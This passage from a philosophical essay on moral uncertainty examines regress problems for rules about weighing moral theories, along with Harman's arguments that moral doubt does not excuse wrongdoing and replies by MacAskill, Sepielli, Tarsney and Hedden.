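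The ladder also has an odd consequence. The authors hold that someone who has never considered a theory is not uncertain about it. So if the agent had never thought about rules for moral doubt, the book's own rule would have applied to her and she should have chosen D. Reading two philosophers has made it appropriate for her to choose an option that this rule ranks far lower.

In a footnote, MacAskill and colleagues admit two other flaws. The ladder doesn't help someone who is uncertain at every level. It also prevents people from acting on a theory unless they are fully certain of it, a problem they credit to Tarsney. Someone who has considered expected choiceworthiness and is 99 per cent sure that it is the right rule must still go up to the next level. MacAskill and colleagues say repairing these flaws is beyond the scope of the book, and describe agents with doubts at every level as unusual.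 But the second flaw makes the first more serious, because anyone who is never completely certain about such things will keep climbing for as long as she keeps thinking.

### Standards that bind people who reject them

The ladder is itself a theory, and a person might reject it. The authors accept that it would apply to her anyway. Borrowing a phrase from John Broome, they say it imposes "strict liability", as a law does when people can break it without knowing. They argue that no theory can avoid this. Even the principle that you should handle moral uncertainty however you see fit applies to people who don't believe it.

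This concedes a good deal to Weatherson, because uncertaintists can no longer object to a standard merely because it applies to people who can't recognise it. The safe option in the medical cases was appealing partly because a doctor who doesn't know which drug is best can't follow the advice to prescribe it. But someone who doesn't know how to weigh moral theories can't follow the advice to weigh them correctly either. The remaining difference is practical, since many people who have no idea how much chimpanzees matter can still see that splitting the drug is the cautious thing to do.

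But the regress doesn't establish Weatherson's main claim, that the most important standards are independent of the agent's moral beliefs. It shows at most that *some* standard must apply whatever people think of it. That standard could be a first-order moral theory, as Weatherson believes, or a rule for acting on moral doubts. Weatherson says it is better to judge people by what is genuinely valuable than by "a technical standard about resolving moral uncertainty". Tarsney takes Weatherson's main reason for this preference to be the charge of fetishism, so the regress gives Weatherson little independent support.

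Weatherson's own remarks about hypocrisy show how an uncertaintist can stop the regress. He holds that hypocrisy depends on what a person believes and values, but denies that this leads to a regress, because people can be wrong about what counts as hypocrisy. Suppose someone's beliefs, credences and values favour B, but she mistakenly thinks that they favour C. If she does C, she is a hypocrite without realising it. If she does B, she is not a hypocrite, or at most is one of some second-order kind.

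An uncertaintist can likewise say that what is appropriate for a person depends on her credences in moral theories but not on her opinions about how to weigh them. Bykvist had already moved in this direction in his earlier paper on environmental ethics. Tarsney quotes his "tentative conclusion" that, when someone is uncertain about rationality itself, there is still an answer about what it is rational for her to prefer, and that it doesn't depend on her views about rationality. If maximising expected value is the correct rule, Weatherson's agent should then choose D, whatever she thinks of rival rules. This reply is simpler than the ladder and gives a better answer, but anyone who gives it is openly accepting a limited form of externalism.

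MacAskill and colleagues also point out that doubts about how to choose are a problem for anyone who believes in rational choice at all. An example in Tarsney's dissertation shows how awkward these doubts can be. George can take a guaranteed 100 units of lifetime welfare or a one-in-ten chance of 2,500. He has 30 per cent credence in a risk-neutral theory, on which the gamble is worth 250, and 70 per cent credence in a risk-averse theory, on which it is worth only 50. The guaranteed option is worth 100 on both theories.

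If George weighs the theories in a risk-neutral way, the gamble scores 110 and the certain option 100. If he uses the risk-averse theory's method, which takes square roots before averaging, the certain option scores 10 and the gamble about 9.7. Each method assumes an answer to the question George wanted to settle, which was how much risk to accept.

Someone with no moral doubts could have the same trouble with an investment. Weatherson agrees that Ricky shouldn't bake with the contents of a bottle that might hold arsenic, so Weatherson too needs some rule for handling risk, and Ricky might doubt that rule. Weatherson can reply that the rule applies to Ricky even if he doubts it. That is a good reply, but an uncertaintist can say the same about Susan.

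### Other ways out

Some philosophers have hoped to avoid even this much externalism. In a 2014 paper on higher-order normative uncertainty, Sepielli suggests that each move to a higher level might permanently eliminate some options. For example, of 26 possible acts, the first move might exclude eight and the next another eleven. He suspects this can be shown in general but leaves the proof for other work.

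Tarsney objects that the list might never get shorter, since at every level an agent may give some credence to a rule that permits each option. If the list does settle at a few options, one might let her choose freely among them, which he thinks MacAskill suggested in his doctoral thesis. But she could doubt that permission too. Weatherson's example also seems to count against Sepielli's hope. In it, option C is permissible on theory X, drops out at the second level because neither rule recommends it, and then returns at the third level as the only acceptable option.

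According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that under moderately strong assumptions, the rules an agent takes seriously will converge on one ranking of the options as she goes up the levels. She can then be certain which option is best without knowing which rule is correct. Roughly, the scores at each higher level can be a compromise between those at the level below, until the remaining differences are too small to matter.

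This would be the most satisfying solution wherever the assumptions hold. They don't obviously hold for Weatherson's agent, because one of her rules yields probabilities, another yields moral values, and the third only specifies what to avoid. In his dissertation, written before Trammell's result, Tarsney saw no reason to expect agreement in general, because every level has possible rules that conflict.

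In other work from 2014, Sepielli distinguishes doubts a person would admit to if asked from doubts she consciously feels. He wouldn't bet his life on what a guitar's strings are, but he can play a chord on one without hesitating, whereas on a banjo he has to work it out. Similarly, a person can act on a rule she isn't certain of, as long as she doesn't consciously feel unsure when she uses it. Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act but doesn't show that they handle moral risk well. He thinks they always take some leap of faith, and that it is better to take it after considering more of their doubts rather than fewer.

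Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, ties the "ought" of moral uncertainty to an agent's best try at doing what she has reason to do. He says an act can't be her best try unless she is sure that it is. On this account, a rule she consciously doubts can't specify her best try. This fits the ladder well, so it too seems to favour C. But it makes the standard depend heavily on how confident she happens to feel.

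Tarsney gives a reason why it is sometimes right to stop thinking, which the book's remark about limited minds did not. Someone choosing an ice cream starts out inclined towards mint chocolate chip, thinks for half a minute, comes to prefer chocolate raspberry, and soon decides that more thought isn't worth the delay. Moral deliberation has downsides too. Once a person expects the downsides of further thought to outweigh its benefits, she should act on her current view of which option is best.

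That reason doesn't help an ideal agent who can think without time or effort. Tarsney accepts one standard for her, the enkratic principle, which applies whatever she believes about it. In its simplest form, it requires people to do what they believe they ought to do. He thinks this is part of what it *means* to be rational. If someone is certain that she has most reason to do something, it is hard to see how doing anything else could be coherent, even if she has a little credence in a principle that forbids it. He argues that no first-order moral theory has a similar claim to be part of rationality itself.

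This is the most promising of these proposals, but much depends on how the principle extends to people who aren't certain. One version requires them to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Weatherson's agent should then choose D, whatever her doubts about the rule. However, the claim that risk neutrality is part of the meaning of rationality is contentious, and Tarsney is reluctant to insist on it.

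A weaker version forbids only *stochastically dominated* options. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Hardly anyone would object to this requirement, but it doesn't help Weatherson's agent. B has the best chance of being permissible, D is sure to avoid anything worse than −5, and C is less likely than B to score below −10. None dominates another, so the requirement allows her to choose any of them.

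Tarsney doesn't decide between the two versions and also considers combining them. On the combined view, an agent must use a stronger method of weighing theories if that method is right for factual risks according to every theory she is comparing. If X, Y and Z all imply that people should maximise expected value when they are unsure of the facts, Weatherson's agent should weigh the theories in the same way and choose D.

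## The father's case and whether moral doubt excuses wrongdoing

Susan knows that she is doing something slightly wrong when she splits the drug, and people who knowingly do wrong usually deserve blame. But it would be strange to blame a doctor for avoiding the risk of a much worse mistake.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who knowingly does wrong doesn't deserve blame if they have a valid excuse. Susan has one, because she has tried hard to work out what is right and still can't tell. They think she would deserve blame if she cared only about avoiding wrongdoing and ignored how serious the different wrongs are.

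They seem right about the blame, but "excuse" is an odd word for Susan's case. Someone who trips and breaks a vase has an excuse, and would act differently given another chance. If Susan faced the same choice with the same doubts, uncertaintists would want her to split the drug again. She also knows that splitting it is wrong, and is ignorant only about the alternatives. Jill is in a similar position when she prescribes a drug she knows isn't the best of the three, and most of us would call her decision justified, not merely forgivable.

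Michael Zimmerman defends a related constraint, that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues replace it with a weaker one, that she never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong *instead of something she believes to be right*. The two are easy to confuse because someone who thinks one option is wrong usually thinks another is right. Susan has no belief about which option is right, so she can split the drug without violating the weaker constraint.

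The authors call the weaker constraint uncontroversial, but it fits badly with their own view. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that one option is right and the other wrong. Most people would say she believes this. If the stakes are much higher in the remaining 10 per cent, maximising expected choiceworthiness can require her to choose the option she believes is wrong over the one she believes is right. In their second chapter, the authors reject a similar principle about people who are *almost certain* which option is wrong, because it conflicts with maximising expected choiceworthiness. So they can keep the weaker constraint only if believing something requires being completely certain of it.

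### The promise to teach a daughter to drive

The best-known case against uncertaintism comes from Harman's (2015) *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, which describes a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Lately he has been listening to a conservative speaker who says that women should not drive and that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. The speaker doesn't dispute any of the father's non-moral beliefs, and the father knows that women are not inherently worse drivers than men. He is 90 per cent sure that he must keep his promise, and 10 per cent sure that teaching her would be gravely wrong.

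Harman doesn't put numbers on the two wrongs. If breaking the promise counts −1 on the father's usual view, refusing to teach her has an expected value of −0.9. If teaching her counts −20 on the speaker's view, keeping the promise has an expected value of −2, so he should refuse. Refusing has the higher expected value whenever teaching her counts more than 9 times as much as breaking the promise.

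Harman thinks the father should obviously teach his daughter. If he refuses, he treats her worse than his son because she is female. She could reasonably resent this, even if she knew he was only trying to avoid a moral risk.

An uncertaintist might object that breaking this promise would not be a minor wrong, and Harman agrees. But counting it as −5 only raises the threshold to 45, and the speaker's view could be more extreme. An uncertaintist who maximises expected value and lets the father's own credences count must accept that *some* father in this position ought, in one sense, to refuse.

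Harman's alternative is actualism, the view that how a person should act, given her state of mind, usually depends on her non-moral beliefs and on which moral theory is actually true. Her moral beliefs matter only when they are evidence about non-moral facts. For example, a police officer has promised to practise her shooting, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. The reason she shouldn't shoot is that she might kill someone, not that she might be doing wrong.

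In another example, an adviser with sound moral views tells a woman that pressing a button is probably a minor duty but has a 10 per cent chance of being gravely wrong. She shouldn't press it, because the advice is evidence that the button might do something like kill an innocent person.

Harman also describes a slaveholder in the early 1800s who is 90 per cent sure that he must beat the people he enslaves when they disobey him, and 10 per cent sure that beating them is deeply wrong. Uncertaintists and actualists agree that he shouldn't beat them, and Harman thinks cases like this are a large part of uncertaintism's appeal. The slaveholder's credences are exactly like the father's, and in both cases uncertaintism can recommend against doing what the man thinks is probably his duty. Following that recommendation seems wise for the slaveholder but shameful for the father, because only the slaveholder's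 doubts are correct.

So moral caution may appeal to readers partly because they already know the answer. This is less likely in Susan's case, since many readers are themselves unsure how much a chimpanzee's welfare matters, and splitting the drug still seems sensible to them.

### Harman's argument from blame

The father's case alone doesn't refute uncertaintism, because uncertaintists agree that in one sense he ought to teach his daughter. Harman's main argument therefore concerns what people *subjectively* should do, meaning what they should do given their state of mind. In one example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. Objectively she shouldn't have given it to him, but subjectively she should have, so she isn't to blame. Harman infers that a person is blameworthy for an act only if she subjectively should not have done it.

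Now consider someone who is certain of a false moral view. According to uncertaintism, what she subjectively ought to do depends on her moral credences, and certainty is just the highest credence she can have. So she subjectively ought to do whatever her false view demands. The argument is then:

1. If uncertaintism is true, certainty in a false moral view exculpates (frees a person from blame for acting on it).
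2. Certainty in a false moral view does not exculpate.
3. So uncertaintism is false.

Harman supports the second premise with the case of Max, who works for a Mafia family. Max is convinced that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people when the family's financial interests require it, and he would be ashamed to let the family down. Harman considers him a paradigm of a blameworthy person.

Anne's false belief excuses her, but this doesn't show that Max's excuses him. Anne doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, whereas Max knows that he is killing innocent people. Her ignorance of the feature that makes her act wrong is enough to explain why she is blameless. We don't need to add that people are blameworthy only if they also realise that such features *make* acts wrong, and without that addition her case gives no reason to excuse Max.

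### Killers who have thought about it

MacAskill and colleagues agree that "mere certainty cannot exculpate". Hitler would be to blame for the Holocaust even if he was certain that it was right. They say Susan is different because she considered all the relevant facts and available moral evidence, and did her best to reach the truth. If she had formed her credences on blind faith, she would not deserve praise for acting on them.

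This explains the difference between Susan and Hitler, but it doesn't fully answer Harman's argument. It accepts the second premise and so must reject the first, but the authors don't say where the first goes wrong. Their introduction is neutral on whether what is appropriate depends on a person's actual credences or on those her evidence justifies, but it is hard to stay neutral here. If actual credences count, killing may be appropriate for a Max who is certain but has never thought about it. Since he is still blameworthy, a person can then be blameworthy for an appropriate act. If only justified credences count, the killing was never appropriate, and the authors can keep the link between blame and what is appropriate.

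Harman anticipates the second option and revises the argument to say that even *justified* certainty in a false moral view doesn't excuse wrongdoing. She imagines a version of Max who has thought about morality as much as most people do and has taken opposing arguments seriously. He believes that other people have fallen for a "wimpy" morality and that what really matters is taking care of your own. His certainty might be justified if testimony can justify moral beliefs, but Harman thinks he is just as clearly to blame as the original Max.

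If Max had heard those arguments, he probably could not be justified in being *certain*. Harman says that ethics is hard and that many people who think carefully about it still get it wrong. That is a good reason to expect people to hold false beliefs, but it is also a reason for them not to be certain. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should all be at least reasonably unsure of our moral views. Suppose Max gives 10 per cent credence to the view that these killings are simply murder. Under an expected-value rule, he should then stop unless he thinks disloyalty is at least a ninth as bad as murder.

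Unfortunately, Max may well think that. Another Max could have never come across a good reason to doubt what his family taught him. If doing one's best excuses wrongdoing, this Max seems to have an excuse for killing innocent people. The authors could insist that nobody who reaches such a conclusion has done his best. But "doing one's best" would then partly mean getting the most important questions right, which is close to Harman's own position.

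Harman's position also has drawbacks. She grants that it would be odd to blame someone for acting on a moral belief if the belief itself were blameless. She therefore has to say that Max is to blame for his belief, however carefully he arrived at it. She argues that believing an act is wrong, for the right reasons, is one way of caring about what makes it wrong. On this view, someone who thinks his wrong act is a duty must care too little about what makes it wrong.

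MacAskill and colleagues accept that such a belief is a way of caring, but reply that someone who has done her best to identify what makes acts wrong has done all we can expect. Harman's inference also has a gap. A parent who never reads to her child may still care about the child enough, even though reading to a child is a way of caring. Harman's conclusion is believable about Max because he knowingly trades innocent lives for money, but much less believable about Susan, whose only failing is that she can't tell whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts.

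In the story it does count, so splitting the drug is slightly wrong. Harman's account seems to imply that Susan is to blame for splitting it, if her doubt means that she cares too little about Charlotte. But if Susan had gambled and given Charlotte all of the drug, she would have done the right thing, so there would be no wrong act to blame her for. It is hard to believe that she deserves more blame for being cautious than for gambling.

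In a footnote, Harman admits to a similarly awkward result. An oracle tells Arthur that he is morally required to press a green button. Arthur has many bad moral views, so he concludes that the button does one of several things he approves of, all of which are in fact wrong. Actualism implies that he shouldn't press it, and apparently that he is to blame if he does, although the oracle is right and the button does something good. Harman grants that this might seem bizarre, but thinks it is less strange if Arthur is also to blame for his moral beliefs.

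### An "ought" that doesn't excuse

Sepielli questions the link between blame and what a person subjectively should do. He suggests that some kinds of subjective "ought" may excuse people who follow them, while the kind that depends on moral beliefs does not. Harman responds to a similar move by arguing that an "ought" based only on a person's moral beliefs would be uninteresting, like the question of what someone should believe about the age of the earth if she considered only the word of one badly informed acquaintance. Sepielli replies that this "ought" is interesting because it identifies the agent's best try, which she needs to know when she is deciding, whether or not it will excuse her afterwards.

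This seems to be the best way to resist Harman's first premise, and it is particularly easy if the "ought" is rational. A burglar can do what is rational given his beliefs and aims and still deserve blame. Bykvist leaves open whether the "ought" is rational or moral, but the choice matters here.

Harman insists that the uncertaintist's claim is a moral one, because we would think that even a man who cared nothing for morality should be cautious. Even if the claim is moral, the first premise doesn't follow from the book. MacAskill and colleagues say that people who take needless moral risks are open to moral criticism. Harman needs the converse, that people who manage their moral risks properly are free from blame. We can criticise drivers for speeding and still blame a getaway driver who keeps to the limit.

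Sepielli's separate reply about the father relies on his version of uncertaintism, which uses what he calls epistemic probabilities, not the agent's own credences. When someone says "there's a slight chance that this is wrong", she expresses her credence, but her claim isn't about herself and can be false even if she sincerely believes it. The father gives 10 per cent credence to the speaker's view, but Sepielli thinks the chance that it is true is about zero, because morality concerns things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not anyone's "proper role". So Sepielli can say that the father should keep his promise.

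This reply avoids endorsing the father's refusal, but only because Sepielli evaluates it from his own point of view. The father will say that there is a 10 per cent chance, and he will refuse if he applies Sepielli's rule as he understands it. The reply also seems to prove too much, because by the same reasoning someone who is sure that chimpanzees count fully would have to say that Susan should give Charlotte the whole vial, whatever Susan's doubts.

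Sepielli's remarks on excuses are more useful. He imagines someone who accepts a complicated theory on which pleasure, autonomy and other things are valuable, but which contains a subtle inconsistency. The theory has no chance of being true, yet her belief in it may still excuse her. Unlike the father's, her failure is one of cleverness rather than character. Sepielli suggests the excuse may depend partly on how likely it is that pleasure, autonomy and the rest really are valuable.

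That fits Susan well, but it needs an addition to deal with Max. Loyalty, the main value in his theory, plausibly matters. His view is so bad because it gives so little weight to the people he kills. So whether a moral belief excuses someone must also depend on what the belief leaves out.

Harman also argues from an analogy with reasoning. If Mary mistakes a bad way of reasoning for a good one, and sees that it would lead her to a certain conclusion, Harman thinks she still shouldn't accept that conclusion, because thinking that an inference is good doesn't make it good. Sepielli agrees, but thinks something would also be wrong if Mary rejected a conclusion that her own standards support. He therefore distinguishes two orders of subjective rightness. The first depends on the probabilities of non-moral facts together with the true moral theory, and the second on the probabilities of moral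 theories. He denies that any overall verdict combines them.

An uncertaintist who lets the father's own credences count could borrow this distinction. The father ought, in the first sense, to teach his daughter and, if the stakes are high enough, ought in the second sense to refuse. His daughter can resent him for not doing what he ought to do in the first sense. The uncertaintist still has to say that in some sense he ought to have refused, but can deny that his daughter has to accept this as a defence.

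### Moral truths and hard sums

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden asks why anyone would want an "ought" that depends on moral doubts. He sees three reasons for one that depends on doubts about *facts*: the relevant facts are often inaccessible to us, we need guidance we can use, and ignorance of the facts often excuses wrongdoing. He tentatively argues that none of these reasons applies to moral doubts.

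He suggests that moral truths may be a priori, meaning that we can know them by reflection alone. If so, anyone could in principle discover them, and a person's evidence, whatever it is, already entails them. He admits that they may be far from obvious, but doubts that we need an "ought" that depends only on what is obvious.

Arithmetic is a good test of this argument. Suppose a nurse has to set a drip immediately, but the correct rate depends on a calculation that would take her an hour. She has narrowed it down to a high setting and a low one. The correct one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, while a middle setting would certainly give partial relief. All the numbers are on the chart, so her evidence entails the answer, but she has no time to work it out. She should obviously choose the middle setting. Telling her to use whichever rate the calculation gives would not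 help her.

Hedden could reply that the nurse's uncertainty about the sum makes her uncertain whether a setting will kill the patient. That is a doubt about a descriptive fact, and he already thinks such doubts affect what people ought to do. This is a fair reply, but it means that a doubt can be relevant even when the truth is discoverable in principle, so moral doubts would have to be irrelevant for some other reason.

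Hedden's second point, about guidance, is that a morally uncertain person often has ordinary reasons to think further, and that if she has to act now, she may just need to decide and think about it later. But Susan has three options and no time, and she wants to know *which* decision to make. Hedden thinks that wanting guidance on how to hedge one's moral bets is fetishistic, although he doesn't object to further moral reflection or to having motives that respond to one's moral beliefs. So this part of his case depends on the charge of fetishism, which has its own problems.

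On blame, he cites an earlier paper by Harman about protesters who yell at women outside abortion clinics. Some of them may have formed their views responsibly, but if abortion is permissible, they still seem blameworthy for the distress they cause. Hedden finds smaller cases less clear. Vegetarians don't usually feel much anger at friends who eat meat, which might suggest that moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. But he thinks this may only show that we are reluctant to condemn people for things we can easily imagine doing ourselves.

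Hedden adds that even if moral ignorance does excuse, it doesn't follow that there is a special "ought" for it. A brutal childhood can excuse a violent man, at least partly, but there is no sense of "ought" in which he ought to have been violent. MacAskill and colleagues don't discuss Hedden in their replies to critics. His point counts against relying too much on Susan's excuse, because even if she is blameless, it doesn't follow that she ought to have split the drug.

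But the violent man couldn't sensibly cite his childhood as a reason for hitting someone, even though it helps explain what he did. Susan, however, can cite her doubt as a reason for splitting the drug, and another doctor with the same doubt could take her advice.
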